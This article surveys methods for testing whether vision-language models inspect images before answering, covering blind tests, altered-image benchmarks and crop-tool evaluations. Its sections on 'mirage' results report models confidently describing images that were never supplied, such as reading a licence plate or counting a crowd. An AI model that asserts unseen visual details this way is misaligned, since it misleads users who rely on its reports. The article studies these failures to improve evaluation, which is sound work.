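# Testing whether vision-language models inspect the evidence before they answer

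## What it means to inspect an image before answering

A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text, including tool calls (written commands that make other software act, for example by enlarging part of a photo). The main models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all vision-language models. People use them to read charts, check forms and look over photographs of equipment. Someone who asks whether a saw still has its guard wants an answer based on the saw in the photo, but the model may instead give the answer that is usually right for saws.

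The most common kind of test, static visual question answering, cannot show whether a model inspected the image before answering. The evaluator gives the model a fixed image and a question once and scores only the answer. Benchmarks such as MMBench and MMMU work this way. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a newer benchmark about finding small things in crowded pictures, argues that high accuracy on such tests may not reveal whether the model relied on the necessary visual evidence.

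### How an image reaches the model

The provider's software first shrinks any image that exceeds a size limit, so a model rarely receives a large photograph at full size. The software then cuts the image into small squares called patches, and a neural network called a vision encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers. Another component converts these lists into visual tokens, which the language model can process alongside the pieces of words in the question. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps after shrinking for four open models, and the commercial developers publish their resizing rules.

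Small details can vanish at the shrinking step. Take a kitchen photo of 3840 × 2160 pixels, in which the lid of a kettle is 60 pixels wide. Anthropic's *Vision* guide specifies patches of 28 × 28 pixels and two size limits, depending on the model. OpenAI's guide specifies patches of 32 × 32 pixels and a detail setting that the developer chooses. Simple proportion then gives the width of the lid that the model receives:

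| Model and setting | Photo after resizing | Width of the lid |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, standard tier | 1456 × 819 | 23 pixels |
| Claude, high-resolution tier (4.7 and later) | 2576 × 1449 | 40 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512 × 288 | 8 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, high detail | about 2100 × 1180 | 33 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, original detail | 3840 × 2160 | 60 pixels |

At low detail, the whole lid spans a quarter of one patch. Google's *Media resolution* setting similarly caps the number of tokens per image. An evaluator who reports a model's score without the setting therefore omits part of the experimental setup.

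To measure how much size matters, Zhang and colleagues sorted the questions in TextVQA, which are about writing in photographs, by how much of the image the answer occupied. The open model LLaVA-1.5 got 50.7% right when the answer filled at least 5% of the image and 39.4% when it filled less than 0.5%. When the researchers added an enlarged crop of the right region, leaving the photo and question unchanged, accuracy on the under-0.5% group rose to 70.0%. GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, rose from 65.8% to 75.6% on the same group. Newer models accept much larger images, but as the table shows, a developer can still lose the lid by picking the wrong setting.

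The same study suggests that a model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes, is not a reliable sign that it has inspected an image. The four open models attended strongly to the correct region even when they failed to read it and answered incorrectly.

### The kettle and its lid

To answer the question "Does the red kettle in this kitchen have its lid?" from evidence, a model must view the scene, inspect the right entity (the red kettle) and verify a part (the lid). It can fail at any of these levels and still say "yes", which will usually be correct because most kettles have lids.

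A kettle may be in the scene but hidden in a cupboard or outside the frame. Ran, Mo and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem with counting mugs in *ROAM-Bench*, a benchmark set in simulated homes. A model may report the right number without having checked every room or seen every mug.

At the entity level, a model shown two kettles may examine the lid of the wrong one. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) tested models on photographs in which several objects fit the description. Better visual access alone did not fix the failure, but a procedure that made the model inspect the candidates and judge them before deciding did.

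A model's expectations mislead it most when the question is about a part of an object. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) built *MissingBench-Verified* from 452 pairs of photographs. They removed a single essential part, such as the spout of a kettle or the handlebar of a bicycle, from one photo in each pair and asked whether that part was visible. Nine models released in 2026 noticed the absence in 40–70% of the edited photos. Human annotators noticed it in 98%, though that figure is somewhat inflated because their answers also decided which photos needed re-editing. On the unedited photos, the same models were right 94–100% of the time.

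An evaluator who had only the original images would have concluded that all nine models inspect parts almost perfectly. A correct "yes" when a kettle has its lid is weak evidence that a model looked at the image, much weaker than a correct "no" when the lid is missing.

### Four facts behind one answer

Four facts are easy to confuse: whether the evidence was available, whether it was delivered to the model, whether it changed the answer, and whether the answer was correct. The evidence was available if the lid, or the bare opening, was somewhere in the scene or in the full-size file. It was delivered if the model received a view that showed it at a readable size. It changed the answer if the model would have answered differently given a different view.

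Evidence can be available in an image without being delivered to the model, and it can be delivered without being used. A lid 8 pixels wide, for example, was available but arguably never delivered. A model can also guess correctly when the evidence was neither available nor delivered. The gap between delivery and use is the hardest to see from outside, because a model that never registered the bare opening and a model that registered it but ignored it both answer "yes".

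Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tried to measure how often two open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, encode the evidence for the right answer but fail to use it. They asked the models about the colour, material or shape of an object. For each wrong answer, they used a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal representations, to check whether the evidence for the right answer was present. Roughly, the probe tests whether the correct word, say "red", ranks above rival colours at the visual tokens that cover the object. By this estimate, the models had encoded the evidence but not used it in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

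Because a probe can be wrong, the researchers derived bounds using versions of the images with the evidence made easier or harder to see. To get the lower bound, they divided how often the probe found no evidence in the original images by how often it found none in the obscured ones, then subtracted the result from one. The lower bound was 77.5% of errors for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen, assuming the altered images give a conservative estimate of the probe's mistakes.

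The cropping experiment, where enlarging the detail fixed many errors, doesn't necessarily contradict this, because Zhang and colleagues looked at writing that could be tiny and Veikherman and colleagues looked at the attributes of objects. Both kinds of failure probably occur, in proportions that depend on the question. Luo and colleagues also ran a probe on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, and the probe separated edited from original photos far better than the model's answers did. They caution that it may have detected traces of the editing instead of the missing part.

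Most evaluators cannot see the model's internal workings, so they rely on what they can log. An episode is one run on one task, from the first input to the final answer. Its inspection record is the log of the views, crops and replies the model received. The evaluator compares this record with an evidence requirement, which specifies the observations or actions that must appear in the record for an answer to count as supported. For the kettle, the requirement might be a view in which the top of the red kettle is unobstructed and large enough to read.

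An answer can be correct even though its episode does not meet the requirement (an unsupported correct answer), or wrong even though it does (a supported wrong answer). Ran and colleagues found both among seven current models. Unsupported correct answers occurred in 100 of 1,540 episodes, excluding one type of task in which the model could work out the answer without the required landmarks. Supported wrong answers were more common. Among episodes that passed the benchmark's stricter evidence checks, GPT-6 Astra answered wrongly in 27 of 170 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 43 of 59, compared with 3 of 73 for people.

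The main kinds of test establish different facts:

| Kind of test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Static visual question answering | The answer was correct; the evidence was available, if a person checked the photo | Whether the detail survived resizing, and whether it mattered |
| Blind test: the same question with the image removed | Whether the image as a whole changes the answer | Which part of the image did so |
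| Interactive benchmark with an inspection record | The evidence was available and delivered; the answer was correct | Whether the delivered view changed the answer |
| Supplied-evidence condition: the evaluator hands over the relevant views | How well the model answers once it has the evidence | Whether the model would have found those views itself |
| Observation replacement: a black, random or otherwise uninformative image takes the place of the one a tool returned | Whether the returned image changed the answer | Whether the model interpreted it correctly |

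### Why a fluent description is not proof

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning often contains a sentence like "the red kettle is on the left burner with its lid in place". A model can write such a sentence without using the image, because it generates the sentence in the same way as any other text and the question has already mentioned the kettle, its colour and the lid. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions that models wrote with an image and those they wrote without one.

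Generating visual material during reasoning does not prove that a model inspected the image before answering. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) examined models that generate visual information as they reason and found that this information was often insufficient for the final answer or even irrelevant to it.

Conversely, an image can influence a model's answer even when the model's reasoning dismisses the image or doesn't mention it. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) compared what a model's reasoning claimed about an image with the image's measured effect on the output. In some cases the model credited an image that had no effect above the study's threshold, and in others it dismissed an image that did. Even when explicitly told to look at the image, Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't mention it in 3.5% of the cases where the image had influenced the result.

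*Mirage Probes* (2026) acknowledges that the output alone cannot show whether an answer came from the attached image. As a proxy, it compares the response with the one the model gives without the image.

### Conversation and interaction

A test can have several turns without being interactive. *MultiVerse*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues, contains 647 conversations of about four turns, each about a single image. GPT-4o wrote the conversations in advance. The later questions get harder, but nothing the model does reveals a new part of the scene. A later turn also does not imply that the model takes a second look at the image. Anthropic explains that Claude has access to every image from earlier turns, so a follow-up question need not include the image again. Four turns about one kitchen photo can test memory and reasoning quite well, but not whether the model would open a cupboard to check what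 is inside.

In an interactive benchmark, what the model sees or learns next depends on the action it chooses. *VeriWorld* (2026), which places models in three-dimensional scenes, uses much the same criterion, that the model should observe, act and receive feedback. A practical check is whether a different action would have produced a different observation. For example, if the left cupboard holds a kettle and the right cupboard holds plates, a model that opens the right cupboard should see the plates.

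In an intermediate case, Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, use an automated examiner that holds a partly structured conversation with the model, asking for clarification or trying to mislead it. This exposed significantly more visual hallucinations than static testing did. Because the examiner asks the questions, the method reveals more about how reliably a model answers under questioning than about where it would choose to look.

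### From moving cameras to zooming models

Interactive visual question answering began in simulated houses, with two papers released in late 2017 and published in 2018. One of them, *Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2017), placed an agent at a random spot in a house and asked it questions such as what colour the car was. The agent had one camera and could only move and turn. The paper contrasted this with ordinary visual question answering, where the model cannot change its view. Its list of objects included a kettle, but it left out very small objects such as light switches and any object that occurred more than once in the house, so the difficulty lay mostly in finding the object in the scene.

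In *IQA*, Gordon, Kembhavi and colleagues (2017) added the ability to open and close things, so their agent might have to open a fridge to find out whether it held lettuce. They paired each question with several arrangements of the room that gave different answers, so always choosing the most likely answer scored exactly 50% on yes/no questions. They also withheld the question from the part of the system that decided where to go, so the agent still moved around the kitchen but its route no longer depended on the question. In a version with perfect object detection and navigation, this reduced accuracy on whether an object was present from 88.6% to 50.0%.

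Wu and Xie (2023) then applied search within a single photograph in V\*. They noted that the vision encoders of the time often worked at 224 × 224 or 336 × 336 pixels, so larger photos had to be shrunk. Their system first checks whether the shrunken image is enough to answer the question. If not, it lists the objects it needs, searches for them by dividing the photo into smaller and smaller sections, and adds the crops to its input before answering. Their benchmark, V\*Bench, has 191 images averaging 2246 × 1582 pixels. The system scored 75.4% on it, compared with 55.0% for GPT-4V and 99.0% for people.

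*ActiView* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes choosing the view part of the test. The model starts with a cropped or low-resolution view of an image and chooses where to zoom or shift. GPT-4o averaged 66.4% on the separate zooming and shifting tests, and people scored 84.7%.

By then general-purpose models were starting to do this unprompted. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced o3 and o4-mini, which could crop, zoom and rotate a user's image while reasoning, without a separate search model. OpenAI reported 95.7% on the V\* benchmark. For evaluators, the larger change was that they could log and check a model's requests to its crop tool, which returns an enlarged view of the part of the image the model selects. These logs have limits. OpenAI noted at launch that a model can make the right tool calls and still misread the results.

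## Checking whether the question can be answered without the image

Before studying where a model looked, an evaluator needs to know whether the question requires the image. In a blind test, the evaluator asks every question once with the image and once without it, keeping the wording, answer options, system prompt, model settings and scoring the same. Suppose the question is whether the red kettle in a photo has its lid. If the model correctly answers yes with the image but also answers yes without it, the correct answer doesn't show that the model inspected the lid.

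The evaluator should also log whether the model answered, declined or returned nothing in the blind run. A refusal and a wrong guess both score zero, but a refusal shows only that the model detected that the image was missing, not whether the question can be answered from its text alone.

### Descriptions of images that do not exist

Models often answer without mentioning that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, circuit diagrams and crowds. They sent the questions to each model with no image and no hint that one was missing. If a question could be mistaken for general knowledge, such as what phase the moon is in, they added an instruction to answer from the image. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage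 rate is the share of responses that did neither.

Every frontier model in the study, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described images that had not been provided more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common evaluation instruction, to base statements on the visual evidence, raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. With no image to look at, Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle when asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide.

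The rate also depends on how the evaluator accesses the model. The same models detected the missing image more often in their consumer apps than through the APIs that evaluators normally use. Stating "Number of attachments: 1" in the prompt removed most of that advantage.

### How much accuracy survives

Phantom-0 has no correct answers, so it can't be used to measure how much images contribute to a benchmark score. To measure this, Asadi and colleagues ran four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks with and without the images or video frames. Three of the benchmarks were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three were medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical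 ones. In all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them.

A text-only model can even come first on an image benchmark. ReXVQA has about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 ReXVQA questions and answers without the X-rays. On held-out test questions, it beat all the frontier models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

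The small model had never seen an X-ray, so it must have learned patterns in the text, such as how the question writers phrase correct options and which findings are common. The frontier models may not rely on the same patterns, but scoring higher than the radiologists on ReXVQA is not enough to show that a model can read an X-ray.

Newer figures show how much the result varies between benchmarks. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, put 4,751 questions from ten sources to three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) and two open ones (Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama 4 Scout). These are the average accuracies on seven of the ten:

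| Benchmark | Subject | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | Writing in photographs | 9% | 84% |
| DocVQA | Scanned documents | 12% | 89% |
| InfographicVQA | Infographics | 34% | 88% |
| VQA-RAD | Radiology | 31% | 67% |
| ReXVQA | Chest X-rays | 61% | 74% |
| MicroVQA | Microscopy | 57% | 60% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Medical examinations | 41% | 43% |

Nobody can guess the total on an invoice they haven't seen, but a medical exam question often describes the patient at length. The models also declined to answer more often on questions about documents and text in photographs, where the image was most necessary.

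The table should be read with caution because GPT-5.5 returned nothing in 79% of its blind runs, and the averages leave those questions out. Most of the models also had a limit of 128 output tokens, which cut off long answers. That limit is probably why accuracy on MMMU-Pro was only 10% even with the images, whereas Asadi and colleagues measured 68–81% for their models. An evaluator who saw only the small gap on MMMU-Pro, from 6% without the images to 10% with them, might wrongly conclude that the images hardly matter.

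The latest models' scores without the image also vary widely between benchmarks. In *HumanVQA* (2026), GPT-6 Luna scored 88.4% with the image and 54.3% without it. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a set of 522 tasks on intuitive visual reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images or video and 6.6% without them.

### Removing the image silently or asking for a guess

Evaluators have often run blind tests by telling the model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with silently removing the image, using GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, and accuracy was lower on all three when they asked for a guess. Silent removal gave the higher score in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, asking for a guess did in five, and the remaining two were ties.

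The researchers think the instruction changes how the model approaches the question. When told that the image is missing, the model reasons cautiously from clues in the text. Otherwise, it behaves as if it had an image and describes a plausible one, drawing on associations and benchmark patterns that cautious reasoning leaves out. Consistent with this, Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM rose when the prompt merely named the benchmark. The researchers inferred this explanation from the models' answers and did not examine the models' internal workings.

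*Mirage Probes* did look inside two open models and proposes that blind answers arise in two ways. In the first, the model answers from the text alone. In the second, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answers from that. To separate them, the study defines a Prior Harnessing Index, which measures how far the question text raises the probability of the correct answer:

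log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For the small open model Ovis2.5-2B, the index averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro. With natural logarithms, this means the question typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable. On VQA-RAD the average was −0.41, so the question text made the correct answer less probable, yet the model still answered most of these questions as if the image were unnecessary. Text clues alone don't explain this well. The study presents the two mechanisms as a hypothesis because it did not test whether intervening on the representations changes the answers.

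An evaluator who only asks a model to guess will underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image. Removing the image without telling the model is the better main test, and it is also closer to what happens when an upload fails.

### Correcting the mirage score for chance

Asadi and colleagues summarise a blind test with the mirage score, which is a model's accuracy without the image divided by its accuracy with it. A model that scores 56% without the image and 80% with it has a mirage score of 0.70.

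The weakness of this measure is that it counts lucky guesses. With four options, a model that learned nothing from the text would still get 25% right, and if it scored 80% with the image its mirage score would be 0.31. Subtracting chance from both figures removes this floor:

(blind accuracy − chance) ÷ (accuracy with the image − chance)

In the example this gives (56 − 25) ÷ (80 − 25) = 0.56. The same correction can be applied to GPT-5.1's published results, using the number of options that Asadi and colleagues list for each benchmark:

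| Benchmark | Options | Blind | With the image | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 4 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 5 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MicroVQA | 5 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |

The corrected scores are lower but still large, so luck does not explain away the finding.

The correction assumes that the model always picks an option. If it often declines, its blind accuracy can fall below chance and the corrected score turns negative, so the evaluator needs to log refusals separately. Neither the raw nor the corrected score shows that the model ignored the image when it had one, because a model that can answer from the text might still check the image.

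### Filtering out questions that models answer blind

An obvious response is to delete the questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure for this called B-Clean:

1. Run each model in the comparison on the whole benchmark with the images silently removed, and list the questions it answers correctly.
2. Delete every question that appears on at least one model's list.
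3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the deleted questions, and delete whatever else it can answer.
4. Run all the models with images on the questions that remain.

They applied the method without its third step, using GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It deleted 75% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 77% in MicroVQA.

Much of this could be luck. If four models guess independently on a four-option question, the probability that all of them are wrong is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. The rule would delete about 68% of such questions even if none of them contained any clues to the answer. If the three models in the study guessed in the same way, it would delete 58% of four-option questions, 49% of five-option questions, and 87.5% of yes/no questions like the one about the kettle's lid.

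Real models don't guess independently, because they share training data and tend to pick the same plausible options. If the three models had answered independently at their blind accuracies on MMMU-Pro, about 85% of the questions would have been deleted instead of 75%. When Ahmed and colleagues applied the rule to their five models, it flagged 61.0% of multiple-choice questions. Pure guessing would be expected to flag 69.9%, and the rule flagged fewer partly because models sometimes declined to answer or returned nothing. They conclude that the flags on multiple-choice and yes/no questions are not very informative. The rule also flagged 17.5% of the other open-ended questions, and this figure is easier to interpret because a lucky guess is much less likely on those questions.

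B-Clean deletes good questions, and it also selects for the models' own mistakes. If a model can't make out an image and falls back on the answer it would have given without it, that answer will be wrong on every remaining question, because the filter has already deleted the questions where it was right. Deleting good questions at random would do little harm beyond making the benchmark smaller and its scores less precise.

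Filtering can push a score below chance. GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% on the full MicroVQA to 15.4% on the 240 questions that survived, where random guessing among five options would give about 20%. The filtering had removed questions that GPT-5.1 answered correctly without the image, including by luck, so the low score isn't evidence that it sees microscope images worse than a random guesser. A model that took no part in the filtering has an unfair advantage on the same questions because its own lucky guesses were not removed. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute or comparing them with those of outside models.

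The filtered rankings are also less reliable than they look. Asadi and colleagues note that rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place on both, finishing 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro and 2.0 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM. With about 430 and 510 questions left after filtering, each score has a standard error of roughly two points, so either swap could easily be due to chance.

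Repeated sampling is a better way to separate lucky guesses from questions that give away their answers. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-6 Astra tried each of the 522 tasks three times without the images or video. It passed 67 at least once but only four all three times. One of the lucky passes was on whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the conductor. The model correctly said no, but its explanation was that the conductor was too far away, which it couldn't have known. Deleting every task passed at least once would have removed 67 tasks, of which perhaps four give away their answers.

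*MMGist* (2026) gives five models from different companies each question without its image, samples eight answers from each model, and computes the accuracy for each question. Average text-only accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. Repeating a question won't alone reveal that a model picks the same option every time for no good reason, so it helps to shuffle the options between attempts.

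Another option is to write questions that are harder to answer by luck. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored between 1% and 9% without the images across all versions of the questions, so there was no large group of questions to filter out.

### Needing the image without needing a close look

A question that a model can't answer without the image may still not require close inspection. For example, a blurry thumbnail is enough to answer "What colour is the kettle?" Similarly, on benchmarks about small details, such as VisualNeedle and V\*Bench, a low text-only score shows that the model needs the image, but not that it found the detail.

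In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an image seven open models need to answer questions about it. They used several benchmarks, mainly POPE, a set of questions about whether a named object is in a photo. The models scored 94–98% on POPE with the original photos and 50–57% with no image. Chance is 50%, so POPE passes the blind test. But when the researchers blacked out 75% of each photo, the models still scored 76–81%.

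A model could score 80% on POPE while seeing only a quarter of each photo, because half of the questions have the answer "no". If it says "no" whenever it can't find the object, it gets all of those right and needs to recognise only 60% of the objects that are present in the full photo. The remaining quarter might show part of the object, or enough of the room to suggest it.

To test reliance on the object itself, Lan and colleagues took the questions whose correct answer was "yes" and altered only the object. This is how often the models still said "yes":

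| Change to the photo | Models answering "yes" |
|---|---|
| None | 93–99% |
| The object's own pixels blacked out | 67–94% |
| A black box over the object and its immediate surroundings | 44–84% |
| The object replaced with an unrelated one | 27–63% |

A "yes" is clearly an error only in the last row. Blacking out an object's exact pixels leaves its silhouette, and a glove-shaped silhouette is decent evidence of a glove. When a box covers the object, a model could reasonably answer "yes" because the object may still be behind it. After a replacement, the correct answer is "no" unless the photo contains a second example. The best of the six models in that test, Qwen3-VL-4B, still answered "yes" 27% of the time, and LLaVA-1.5-7B 63% of the time.

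Adding an "unknown" option did not reliably lead Qwen3-VL-32B to abstain. The model chose it for 81% of photos mixed with heavy noise, but for only 5% of photos that were three-quarters black and for none of the questions asked without an image, where it had the least information.

### Removing a part or contradicting what is usual

A test of close inspection should alter the detail the question is about, so that it contradicts what the model expects. Luo and colleagues did this by removing parts of everyday objects from photographs, using an AI image editor in 64% of cases and a manual eraser in the rest. They asked models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible, and asked the same question about the original photo.

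A model that always said "visible" would get every original right and every edited photo wrong, for an average of 50%. The nine models averaged between 67.9% (MiMo v2.6 Pro) and 83.6% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). All nine failed to report that the part was missing in 73 of the 452 edited photos. In their wrong answers, models more often called the missing part "clearly visible" than "hard to see".

Naming the removed part in the question might have suggested to the models that it was there. To check, Luo and colleagues left out the part's name and asked five of the models to list every part they could see. The five models ranked in the same order as before, and each model's score was within eight points of its earlier one after adjusting for parts that it also left out when describing the originals.

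The researchers also gave the models a simulated object-detector report with the correct result, that the part was not found. When the report came before the question, average accuracy on the edited photos rose from 50.6% to 57.7%. When it came after the model's first answer, along with a request to reconsider, average accuracy reached 66.1%, but 44–85% of the initial errors remained, depending on the model. The researchers never paired the report with an intact object, so the experiment can't show whether the models re-examined the image or just relied on the report.

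In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to other expectations. Their benchmark, PriVE-Bench, pairs ordinary images with 1,469 altered versions in five areas: missing parts, counts, fashion logos, features of common objects, and brain scans in which the tumour region comes from a different type of MRI. For each question, they recorded both the answer that matches the image and the usual answer. They then report a prior-following error rate, the share of responses that gave the usual answer when the image contradicted it.

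GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the ordinary images to 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. Almost all the wrong answers were the ones normally expected. On the altered images, GPT-5 gave the expected answer 51.3% of the time and some other wrong or unclear answer only 2.0%. Counting was hardest. Averaged over these two models and six open ones, accuracy was 17.0% on altered counts, such as a creature with the wrong number of wings, compared with 83.1% on the ordinary images.

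These figures probably overstate the problem in normal use, because the prompts mentioned the usual fact before asking the question. They measure both whether a model looks at the image and whether it can resist a misleading cue.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether extra views help. Showing the ordinary and altered images side by side improved accuracy for seven of the eight models, including a 7.8-point gain for GPT-5, but made missing parts harder to notice. They also supplied either a crop of the relevant region or the full image with an enlarged panel. The better of the two raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8. For the six open models, the better option changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +0.5 points. They had centred these views on the right spot, so failure to find the detail can't explain the remaining errors.

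### Showing the wrong image

A model may also learn to recognise an empty input without learning to check a real one. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by pairing each of 1,000 questions with four inputs: the correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field (another chest X-ray, for example) and a wrong image from a different field. For the last three inputs, they counted a response as a mirage unless it pointed out the problem or described what the image really showed.

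The ten initial open models produced mirages on 45–88% of the invalid images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had the lowest rate, did so on 74% of black images, 38% of wrong images from the same field and 24% of wrong images from another field. An automated judge labeled the responses. Compared with human labelers, it called too many responses mirages, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

The researchers then trained the models to decline when the image was blank or wrong. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, the rate fell to 0.4% on black images and 3.5% on images from another field, but only to 24.4% on wrong images from the same field. The model also refused 14.8% of valid images, up from 2.6%.

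In a separate experiment, a version trained only on valid and black images never produced a mirage on a black image, but it produced one on 92% of the wrong images of either kind. An evaluator who tested that model only on black images would have missed this failure.

For the kettle question, a same-field control would be a photo of another kitchen with no red kettle in it. The model should answer that it can't find the kettle, regardless of its prior assumptions about lids. Evaluators can make the same kind of swap later, with images a tool returns during an episode. They must check that the substitute doesn't fit the question by chance. Ahmed and colleagues audited 3,000 same-field pairs and found two in which the substitute plausibly fit.

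## Writing questions that one look cannot answer

A question can pass the blind test and still need only one look at the image, like the one about the kettle's colour. To test whether a model looks more closely, an evaluator has to write questions that can't be answered from the first view of the whole image. Checking that they can't takes two more runs of every question with the whole image, one without tools and one with a crop tool.

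### Building a test out of tiny details

Researchers at Tencent and Peking University wrote the 300 questions in *VisualNeedle* (posted in May 2026) for this purpose. They started with crowded images: street views, scanned documents, shop shelves, bookcases and maps. Clutter mattered more to them than size. Segmentation software finds an average of 352 separate regions per image, compared with 141 in HR-Bench, an earlier test of high-resolution photographs that have about five times as many pixels.

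The researchers then searched each image at full resolution for a "needle", a small but still recognisable detail such as a distant shop sign or the colour of someone's clothes, and drew a box around it. Of the 300 boxes, 297 cover at most 1% of the image, and half cover no more than 0.1%. In an image of average size, about 7.5 million pixels, 0.1% is the area of a square roughly 86 pixels a side.

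The question has to specify which object to find without revealing the answer. One question asks for the sixth book on the shelf below Lu Xun's *Dawn Blossoms Plucked at Dusk*. The answer is *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, which nobody would guess from the question. To find it, a model has to locate one small title, move down a shelf and count to the sixth book.

*PixelEyes* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter rule for its own test, Pinpoint-Bench. Questions may not mention a position, such as the bottom-left corner, or a prominent landmark, such as a huge bridge, because the model could use either to decide where to crop. A landmark as small as a book title probably does less harm, since the model has to search for that too.

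Finally, other members of the *VisualNeedle* team checked that each question was clear and had only one answer, and that the detail was visible up close but not at a glance. They judged visibility by eye, but a model may get more or less from the whole image than a person does.

A small target doesn't guarantee that a question needs a second look. The targets in Pinpoint-Bench average 0.07% of the image, yet Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, answered 46% of the questions correctly with no search procedure added. Some of those answers may be lucky, because the scoring accepts several names for the same colour. But an evaluator relying on target size would have expected a much lower score, so the run without tools is necessary.

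### Scores with and without the crop tool

The *VisualNeedle* researchers tested nine models that were available in spring 2026. These are the results for six of them. The two columns for the whole image are averages of three runs:

| Model | Question only | Whole image, no tools | Whole image and crop tool | Crops per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 16.3% | 56.0% | 3.7 |
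| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7% | 15.1% | 48.0% | 3.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 8.3% | 17.9% | 31.8% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3% | 14.3% | 31.2% | 11.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6.7% | 10.8% | 19.3% | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 11.4% | 1.6 |

None of the nine models reached 10% from the question alone or 20% from the whole image. In the question-only run, the models were told that they had no image and were asked for their best guess, which tends to give lower scores than removing the image silently. That probably matters less here, because the questions are open-ended and their wording offers few clues to the answer.

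One look raised scores by 3 to 11 points across the nine models (the second column minus the first). The crop tool added another 3 to 40 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 56.0%, compared with 63.0% for the majority answer of three people.

Questions about writing are harder to answer from one look than questions about colour. Averaged over the nine models, accuracy on questions about writing rose from 11% without the tool to 38% with it. Accuracy on questions about colour rose less, from 18% to 30%. A blurred patch still has a colour, and there are few colours to guess from. An evaluator who wants a question that one look can't answer is therefore better off asking what the label on a kettle says than what colour its handle is.

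### Two older tests near their ceiling

V\*Bench and HR-Bench also set out to test small details in large photographs. Gong and colleagues describe both as starting to saturate, with some models already above 90%. The *VisualNeedle* researchers ran their nine models on these tests too. Each cell below gives a model's accuracy from the question alone, then its accuracy with the image and the crop tool:

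| Model | VisualNeedle | HR-Bench | V\*Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% → 56% | 47% → 88% | 46% → 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% → 31% | 44% → 95% | 42% → 97% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 6% → 11% | 40% → 84% | 34% → 93% |

The older tests are multiple-choice, so lucky guesses account for part of their higher text-only scores. The scores with tools enabled show the difference between the tests more clearly. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B are 45 points apart on *VisualNeedle* but only 5 points apart on V\*Bench, which no longer distinguishes a model that searches well from one that hardly searches.

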